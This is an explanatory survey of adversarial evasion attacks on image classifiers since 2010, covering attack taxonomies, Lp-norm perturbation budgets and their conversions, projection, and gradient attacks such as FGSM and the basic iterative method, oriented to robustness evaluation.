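# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers since 2010: the families of attack and how their size and strength are measured

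## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are classified

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered or created so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice even when comparing the two images, yet still make the model switch from the correct label to a wrong one, with high confidence in both. Researchers call the procedure that produces such images an attack, even though most people who run attacks are researchers testing their own models or each other's.

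These attacks take place after training, against a model whose parameters stay fixed. Security researchers call them evasion attacks. Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate subject.

### What the attacker works with

An image classifier is a function from a list of pixel values to a label. Three datasets supply most of the images in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs of varying size in a thousand classes, and many models take a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to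 1. A change of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second, so a perturbation size must be reported with its scale.

Write x for the image, m for the number of values in it and y for its correct label. For each of k classes the model computes a score, the logit Zᵢ(x), and the label f(x) is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

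A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on the image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL(x, y), which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a linear classifier with score g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient of the score is w for every image, so changing the same pixels always has the most effect. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image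 and changes as the attacker modifies the image.

### Two papers from 2013

The idea of adversarial attacks is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently introduced gradient-based methods for finding adversarial examples, and one of them applied its method to deep networks.

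The first group came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues; work from 2013, online copy from 2017) considers a detector that gives each sample a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and lowers its score as far as possible while staying within a set distance d_max of the start. The algorithm takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step ends too far from the start, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region, which is called projection. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

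They first showed the method on MNIST, using a linear classifier trained on 100 digits to distinguish threes from sevens. The attack could change the grey levels of a "3" by up to 5,000 in total, in 500 steps of 10 each. This averages a little over 6 per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. The classifier labelled the resulting image a "7", though it only weakly resembled one.

The main experiment concerned PDF malware, where an attacker can easily add keywords to a file but can hardly remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who could not see the classifier, and instead trained a copy (a surrogate model) on 100 files that the real one had labelled, did only slightly worse. The neural networks in the test looked much harder to evade because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to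 zero and the search stalled on most files. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards regions full of legitimate files, far more of the attacks on those networks succeeded. In this situation, which later work calls gradient masking and which has since misled many defenders, the gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

The second group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to look for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a label of their choosing, and they found such a perturbation for every image they tried, on every network. One figure shows varied ImageNet photographs that AlexNet, then a leading network, labels "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

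Random noise is much less effective than adversarial perturbations at causing errors. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of one small network to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. The directions that cause errors are evidently rare, so an attacker has to search for them.

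### How wide the definition should be

Szegedy and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an image that the model had classified correctly but misclassified after an "imperceptible" change. Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored that work, later used a much wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err. Other definitions fall between these two. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) requires the input to closely resemble one that the model classifies correctly. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues doesn't require a close resemblance, but it describes a "modified" sample, which implies an original.

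The wide definition includes garish printed patches, rotated photographs, stickers on road signs, and images that a generator produces without an original. It also fits what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and others of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image model had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures without using optimisation, and few of the results would count as imperceptible.

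An advantage of the narrow definition is that a change nobody can see cannot alter the correct label, so any change in the model's answer is an error. If the change is visible, somebody has to decide what the altered image now shows. When Biggio and colleagues added the term that favours typical members of the target class, their altered "3" became a mixture of a "3" and a "7", and it is not obvious that a classifier answering "7" is wrong. Most of the literature limits the size of the change and assumes that the label stays the same. The wide definition is better for a survey of attacks, as long as there is some reason to think that each attack preserves the original label.

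### One problem, two forms

Let δ be the perturbation, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original image x. The attacker wants the model to misclassify x + δ and wants δ to be small. Every value of x + δ must also lie between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. Most papers measure the size of δ with an Lp norm, a formula that reduces the perturbation to one number, ‖δ‖. L0 is the number of values that changed, L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the size of the largest single change.

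The two aims conflict, since a bigger change makes an error easier to get. One way out is to cap the size and get as much error as possible for it. This gives the fixed-budget form:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The cap ε is the perturbation budget. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, they minimise L(x + δ, t) under the same constraints. Biggio and colleagues also posed their problem with a budget, d_max, because an example that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole budget.

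The other way out is to insist on the error and make the size as small as possible. This is the minimum-norm form, the one that Szegedy and colleagues chose:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

with f(x + δ) = t in place of the first condition when the attacker wants the label t. A condition on the label is awkward to optimise because the label jumps from one class to another. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of size and loss, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

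An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem also gives the answers to the fixed-budget problem. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has size below 0.01 for two of the nine, between 0.01 and 0.03 for four, and above 0.03 for three. Robust accuracy, the accuracy under attack, is then 70% at a budget of 0.01 and 30% at 0.03. The nine minimum sizes determine robust accuracy at every budget, and a plot of it against the budget ε is called the robustness curve (some papers write "security evaluation curve"). Each run of a fixed-budget attack gives only one point on that curve, but it can take less computation, and one point is often enough for a comparison.

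The reported attack success rate can depend on which images are counted. Among the same ten images, an attack with a budget of 0.03 makes the model misclassify six of the nine it had classified correctly, a success rate of 67%. Counting the image that the model had already misclassified as another success would raise the rate to 70%.

No practical attack solves either problem perfectly, because the loss of a deep network has many local optima. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example of that size exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, since a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

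### Adversarial training

Many later attacks earn their reputation on models that defenders have hardened by adversarial training, the standard defence. At each training step the defender runs an attack on the current model, replaces the training images with the adversarial examples it finds, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters θ on those. In symbols, the defender looks for the θ that minimises the average over the training set of

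max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

so that a fixed-budget attack sits inside the training loop. Vassilev and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing the method and Madry and colleagues with developing it. They add that stronger attacks during training give more resilient models, and that the price is heavy computation and, usually, lower accuracy on unaltered images. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried an early form. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, and its ordinary test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights. They were after better accuracy on clean images, which is close to the opposite of what adversarial training has come to mean.

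### The axes along which attacks differ

A result about an attack makes sense only together with its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label. With a thousand classes, targeted attacks are much harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Fabio Roli, calls untargeted attacks error-generic and targeted attacks error-specific. These terms are less common but arguably clearer, because in work on poisoning "targeted" means that the attacker has picked particular images to spoil.

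An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, with access to its parameters and gradients, to black-box, with access to neither. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems, but researchers use them because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one who knows less. Full knowledge includes knowledge of the defence, and an attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

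Black-box attackers also differ in what they get back from the target model. Some see the scores for every class, as logits or probabilities, while others see only the final label. An attacker with a surrogate model may see no output from the target, and instead builds the adversarial example on the surrogate in the hope that it transfers. Each use of the target model is a query, and queries are the main resource a black-box attack uses. Papers should state whether they count only forward passes or backward passes too.

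Attacks also differ in scope. Most compute a new perturbation for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to.

Attacks vary most in the kind of change the attacker may make. *Wild Patterns* distinguishes dense changes, which alter the whole image slightly, from sparse ones, which alter a few pixels. Lp norms suit both kinds, but they are a poor measure of patches, rotations and colour shifts. Physical attacks, in which the attacker prints something and puts it in front of a camera, have to work across distances, angles and lighting that the attacker does not control.

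### How published taxonomies divide the field

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on machine learning in general, not only on image classifiers, by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion attacks occur at deployment and violate integrity, meaning that they make a system produce wrong outputs instead of blocking access to it or leaking private data. Vassilev and colleagues divide evasion attacks into white-box and black-box, and divide the black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based (label-only). They cover transfer attacks under a separate heading.

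*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* sorts evasion attacks into five types, almost entirely by the attacker's access to the model: gradient-based, score-based, decision-based, and two types of transfer attack that differ in the data the attacker uses to build the surrogate model. It classifies both transfer types as decision-based attacks.

The clearest disagreement is over transfer attacks. Grouping them with decision-based attacks makes sense when the attacker queries the target for labels and trains the surrogate on them, but less sense when the attacker trains several models on public data and never queries the target before the attack. Vassilev and colleagues cover both practices under a separate heading. The PDF experiment with 100 relabelled files shows how differently the two schemes can classify the same attack. The attacker knew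 the features and the type of classifier and had data from the same source, so the attack is gray-box in NIST's terms but would probably be black-box and decision-based under the 2021 scheme.

A weakness of NIST's scheme is that it mixes axes. It lists universal and physical attacks as subtypes of white-box evasion, though "universal" describes scope and "physical" describes the kind of change. Vassilev and colleagues themselves note that universal perturbations carry over between network architectures, so an attacker could compute one on a surrogate and use it on a model they have never seen. Such an attack belongs in two of the scheme's categories, an overlap that separate axes avoid.

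NIST (2026) released a public draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft keeps the same top-level hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it now focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and adds a separate index for these. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

The table below classifies sixteen attacks along the five axes and gives the form of the problem each one solves. Vassilev and colleagues mention all sixteen. Several have later variants, but the entries describe the original versions.

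| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Output used | Scope | Change | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-descent evasion (Biggio and colleagues) | two classes only | white-box or surrogate | gradients | one image | L1 | fixed-budget |
| L-BFGS attack (Szegedy and colleagues) | targeted | white-box | gradients | one image | L2 | minimum-norm |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) | untargeted | white-box | gradients | one image | L∞ | fixed-budget |
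| Iterative FGSM | either | white-box | gradients | one image | L∞ | fixed-budget |
| Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) | either | white-box | gradients | one image | L∞ or L2 | fixed-budget |
| DeepFool | untargeted | white-box | gradients | one image | L2 | minimum-norm |
| Carlini-Wagner | targeted | white-box | gradients | one image | L0, L2 or L∞ | minimum-norm |
| Universal perturbation | untargeted | white-box | gradients | most images | L2 or L∞ | fixed-budget |
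| Printed eyeglass frames | either | white-box | gradients | photos of one person | physical, frames only | neither |
| Road-sign stickers | targeted | white-box | gradients | views of one sign | physical, stickers only | neither |
| Zeroth-order optimisation | either | black-box | scores | one image | L2 | minimum-norm |
| Natural evolution strategies | targeted | black-box | scores | one image | L∞ | fixed-budget |
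| Boundary Attack | either | black-box | label | one image | L2 | minimum-norm |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | either | black-box | label | one image | L2 or L∞ | minimum-norm |
| Sign-OPT | either | black-box | label | one image | L2 | minimum-norm |
| Substitute-model attack | untargeted | black-box | outputs, to train a surrogate | one image | depends on the attack run on the surrogate | usually fixed-budget |

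## Measuring a perturbation with norms

Most of the attacks in the table above limit or minimise an Lp norm, and the choice of norm determines what the attacker may do to the picture. For a perturbation δ with n values, the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The four versions introduced earlier permit different kinds of change:

- L0 is the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0. An L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels as drastically as they like, even from black to white. Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but the literature treats it as one.
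- L1 is ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|. The attacker may spend the whole budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.
- L2 is ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the Euclidean distance. Squaring makes one large change cost more than several small ones with the same total.
- L∞ is ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the value that the general formula approaches as p grows. Every pixel may change by up to ε and none by more.

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) uses the term "norm ball" for the set of points within a given distance of a centre. Only the L2 ball is round. For a two-pixel image, the L∞ ball is a square and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner.

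For example, adding δ = (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.4) to a four-pixel greyscale image x = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), with pixel values from 0 to 1, gives (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0.4). Three values change, so the L0 size is 3. The L1 size is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1, the L2 size is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.6, and the L∞ size is 0.4.

All four norms compare the images position by position. A small shift or rotation can therefore produce a large distance between two pictures that look alike, as Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*.

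### Why equal numbers are not equal strengths

For any perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁. In the other direction the number of values comes in:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation reaches both limits when it changes every value by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 and an L1 size of up to 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96. An ImageNet image at 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 size of up to about 6.1.

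The same budget therefore allows very different changes under different norms. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they can change one value by half its range, or every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. With an L1 budget of 0.5, they can also change one value by half its range, but if they change every value equally, each changes by only about 0.04 levels.

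How much a perturbation of size ε can change a linear classifier's score depends on the norm used to measure it. If the score is w·x and all n weights have the same magnitude m, the largest possible change is εmn under L∞, εm√n under L2 and εm under L1. On CIFAR-10 these are in the ratio 3,072 to 55 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the L∞ case to explain why adversarial examples exist, because a perturbation's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels even when its L∞ size stays the same.

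Researchers use a different budget for each norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, for reasons covered in the later section on budgets. None of these budgets allows every perturbation that another allows. For example, changing every value in an image by one level (1/255) is within the L∞ budget, but it gives an L1 size of 12.05, just over the L1 budget. The L1 budget allows twelve values to change from 0 to 1, which the L∞ budget rules out.

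Robustness in one norm is a poor predictor of robustness in another. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained against L∞ attacks. At the usual perturbation budget for each norm, its robust accuracy was 48.1% for L∞, 59.8% for L2 and only 7.7% for L1.

Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), constructed a case where robustness to L∞ perturbations unavoidably conflicts with robustness to L1 perturbations. Their data have one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it. A classifier that uses the strong feature withstands any L∞ perturbation below 1, but an L1 attacker can defeat it by concentrating the whole perturbation on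 that feature. Adding up the weak features instead protects a classifier against large L1 perturbations, but a tiny L∞ perturbation that shifts all of them at once defeats it. They proved that, for suitable small limits on perturbation size, every classifier's error averaged over the two kinds of attack is at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

The trade-off between L1 and L∞ robustness is less severe on real images. Croce and Hein trained their network for three more passes through the training data, this time with both L1 and L∞ attacks. Its robust accuracy rose from 7.7% to 48.7% for L1 and fell only from 48.1% to 44.3% for L∞.

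Robustness in both of these norms also gives some protection in L2. A formula from *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) gives the largest L2 ball that fits inside the L1 and L∞ balls taken together:

radius = √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (n − 1))

For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the guaranteed L2 radius is about 0.22, less than half the usual L2 budget. For a linear classifier it rises to about 0.61, because every point on a straight line between two safe perturbations is also safe. Deep networks do not necessarily have this property, although Croce and Hein expected the linear figure to hold roughly for them too.

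An L∞ ball may exclude images of other classes simply because it contains fewer images than the L2 ball it is compared with. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) therefore compares balls of equal volume, and concludes that the right norm depends on the application.

### Reporting choices that change the number

Two papers that use the same norm may report different numbers for the same perturbation, most often because they use different pixel scales. Moving from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-255 scale multiplies L1, L2 and L∞ sizes by 255 and does not change L0. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) has L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 on the 0-to-255 scale, which equal 1.2 to 18.8 on the 0-to-1 scale. Jordan and colleagues give one L∞ limit as 8/255 in their text and as 8 in a table.

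Such differences can mislead specialists too. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) retested a model by Madaan and colleagues, whose paper gave an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Madaan and colleagues confirmed that their reported robust accuracy of 55.0% was for a budget of 12. Under Croce and Hein's attacks, the model's robust accuracy fell from 60.6% at a budget of 8 to 51.9% at a budget of 12.

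The L0 size of a change to a colour image depends on whether pixels or colour values are counted. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. They see little sense in a threat model where the attacker may change a pixel's red value but not its blue one. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, an earlier L0 attack, counts each colour value separately, and so does the attack library that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge present in *Foolbox* (2017). Changing all three colour values in ten pixels therefore has an L0 size of 10 by the first method and 30 by the second.

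Instead of an L2 size, some papers report root-mean-square distortion, ‖δ‖₂ / √n, which averages over the image's n values. Szegedy and colleagues used it for their MNIST results, so their figure of 0.065 corresponds to an L2 size of 28 × 0.065 = 1.82. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses it on the 0-to-255 scale and reports values around 23 for ImageNet models. On a 224 by 224 crop, that is 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale and an L2 size of about 35. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as "Euclidean (root-mean-square)" distance, but they do not average, since one fully changed pixel in their example has an L2 size of 1.

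Relative distortion is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂. This ratio is independent of the pixel scale but varies with the image's brightness. The same perturbation has twice the relative distortion if every pixel value in the image is halved.

The table gives all these measures for the four-pixel example. The last column shows how each one grows if the same pattern of changes covers an image with more values.

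| Measure | Size on the 0–1 scale | Size on the 0–255 scale | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 3 | n |
| L1 | 1 | 255 | n |
| L2 | 0.6 | 153 | √n |
| L∞ | 0.4 | 102 | none |
| Root-mean-square | 0.3 | 76.5 | none |
| Mean squared | 0.09 | 5,852 | none |
| Relative distortion | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Because of this growth, an L2 or L1 budget means little without the image resolution. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so allowing the same average change per value requires an L2 budget 7 times as large and an L1 budget 49 times as large. The next table converts common L∞ budgets and gives the largest L2 and L1 sizes they allow, on the 0-to-1 scale.

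| L∞, 0–255 scale | L∞, 0–1 scale | CIFAR-10: L2 | CIFAR-10: L1 | ImageNet: L2 | ImageNet: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.22 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 590 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.43 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 1,181 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.87 | 48.2 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 3.48 | 192.8 | 24.3 | 9,445 |

Preprocessing can add another conversion, because many models subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 0.1 on the normalised values is 0.025 on the original ones, or about 6 levels out of 255. If it differs between channels, an L2 ball in the normalised values is an ellipsoid in the original ones, and no single factor converts the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be read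 as a change of 25 levels. Their best-known example, on ImageNet, has an ε of 0.007, which they explain is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's input conversion. On a 0-to-1 scale, that step would be 0.0039.

Rounding matters for the smallest perturbations. Saving an attack's output as an ordinary image file moves each value by up to half a level, which can add up to an L2 distance of 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects a one-step attack with an ε of 0.1, but their own perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them. They therefore followed rounding with a search that changed one pixel value at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked as a valid image. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used an L∞ budget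 of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, where others use 8/255. These budgets are nearly equal, but in whole levels the first allows a change of at most 7 and the second allows 8.

Clipping to the valid range makes a perturbation smaller than its stated size. Suppose an attacker subtracts the example's δ instead of adding it. The result is (0.4, 1.2, 0, −0.4), which clipping turns into (0.4, 1, 0, 0). The intended L2 size was 0.6, but the actual change is (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), with a size of 0.28. This is a particular problem for random noise, which experimenters often use as a baseline: clipped noise is weaker than its label, so the comparison flatters the attack. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact way to find the factor η for which

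‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ₚ = ε

As η grows, more values reach the end of their range and stop changing. Between the points where this happens, the p-th power of the perturbation's size is a linear function of ηᵖ, so an algorithm can sort these points and solve for η directly. In the example, the factor η is 2.83.

### Projection onto the budget

Maini and colleagues use the standard definition of projection, which picks the permitted perturbation closest to the current one in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the budget. For L∞, this means limiting each value separately:

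P(δ)ᵢ = max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

For L2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation if it is too long:

P(δ) = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

With a budget of 0.3, the perturbation (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.4) becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0, 0.3) under L∞ and (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2) under L2.

Under an L∞ limit, each altered value must lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε and also between 0 and 1, so the attack can apply the two limits one after the other. Under an L2 limit, shrinking the perturbation and then clipping the pixel values gives a valid image within the budget, though not always the closest one.

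L1 is more awkward. Ignoring the pixel range, projection reduces the magnitude of every change by the same amount λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero, with λ chosen so that the total is ε. Earlier L1 attacks did this and then clipped the image. Croce and Hein showed in *Mind the Box* that this order of operations wastes budget. Take two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.2, a proposed change of (0.8, 0.6) and an L1 budget of 0.6. Reducing both changes by 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.2). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.2), half the budget. The exact projection takes account of the room γᵢ that each pixel has in the direction of its change. The magnitude of each change becomes

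max(0, min(|δᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

with λ again chosen to make the total ε, unless the clipped change already fits the budget. Here λ is 0.1 and the result is (0.1, 0.5), which uses the whole budget. The computation is dominated by sorting, as it is for the ordinary L1 projection.

The pixel range matters most for L1 because the usual budget of 12 is much larger than the most a single value can change, which is 1. Without that limit, the most effective step against a linear score would put the whole budget into one value. In an image of uniformly random pixels, a value can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, and Croce and Hein calculated that the best valid step changes about 25 values. In their simulations, project-then-clip landed far inside the L1 ball when a step changed few values, so an attack using it could hardly reach some of the permitted images. Using the exact projection instead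 strengthened nearly every L1 attack they tried, including their own L1-APGD.

The set of images within an L0 budget is not convex, because averaging two perturbations that change different pixels gives one that changes all of those pixels, which can exceed the budget. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) proves that the smallest convex set containing all of these images is the intersection of the valid pixel range and a modified L1 ball.

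## Gradient attacks within a fixed budget

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the simplest fixed-budget attack from their linear argument for why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8/255. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, every change raises the score, for a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The two perturbations have the same size in every Lp norm, but the first moves the score about 55 times as far.

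For a deep network, the attacker can treat the loss near the image as if it were linear. With g = ∇ₓL(x, y), the approximation is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

The last term is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ budget the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and the best choice has the same sign as gᵢ and the largest permitted magnitude. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

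δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. When such a classifier was trained to distinguish threes from sevens in MNIST, FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

FGSM also worked on networks that are far from linear. With the same ε of 0.25 on all ten MNIST digits, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at an ε of 0.1 on the preprocessed scale. Goodfellow and colleagues reported no error rate for ImageNet, only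 the single example with an ε of 0.007.

### Evidence against the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption behind this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper's algorithm finds every point on a line between two images where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas both would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held strictly. In normally trained networks, this line usually crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did.

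Neighbouring pieces might still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared gradients. On average, the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250%. They found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the image. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, which counts against the view that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

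These results refute the strict version of the explanation, but FGSM can work even if that version is false. The loss rises as long as the gradient keeps enough of its original signs along the way for the sum of the products to stay positive, and small contributions still add up across thousands of pixels. The results do weaken the claim that one gradient describes the whole region within the budget, so an attacker who recomputes the gradient along the way should do better.

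### The steepest step under each norm

An attack that takes several steps needs a rule for turning the gradient g into a step δ. The usual rule is to pick the δ that maximises g·δ among all steps of a given size. The result depends on the norm used to measure size.

Under L∞, the best step is the sign of the gradient multiplied by the step size, as in FGSM. Under L2, g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to the permitted length. Under L1, changing value i raises the loss by up to |gᵢ| per unit of change, so the best step changes only the value with the largest |gᵢ|. The table shows the three steps for a four-pixel image with g = (3, −4, 0, 12) and a step size of 0.1, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

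| Norm | Steepest step | Step in the example | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) | 1.9 |
| L2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.023, −0.031, 0, 0.092) | 1.3 |
| L1 | ε on the value with the largest gradient | (0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 1.2 |

Under all three norms, the length of the step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. Even a very small gradient produces a full-length step, unless the computer has rounded the gradient to zero.

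### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned FGSM into the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM starts from the original image and repeatedly adds α · sign(g), where g is the gradient at the current image and α is a small step size. After each step, it clips every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. They set α to one level out of 255 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for an ε of 8 and 20 for an ε of 16. This is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its permitted range with a few steps to spare.

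"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM and BIM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Increasing the budget, ε, made little further difference until it reached 32, when the perturbation was beginning to destroy the picture. BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM at every ε below 48.

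Many of the errors caused by untargeted attacks were uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a version that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image. It computes the loss for that class and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it. Even at fairly small budgets, this version made the network misclassify most images.

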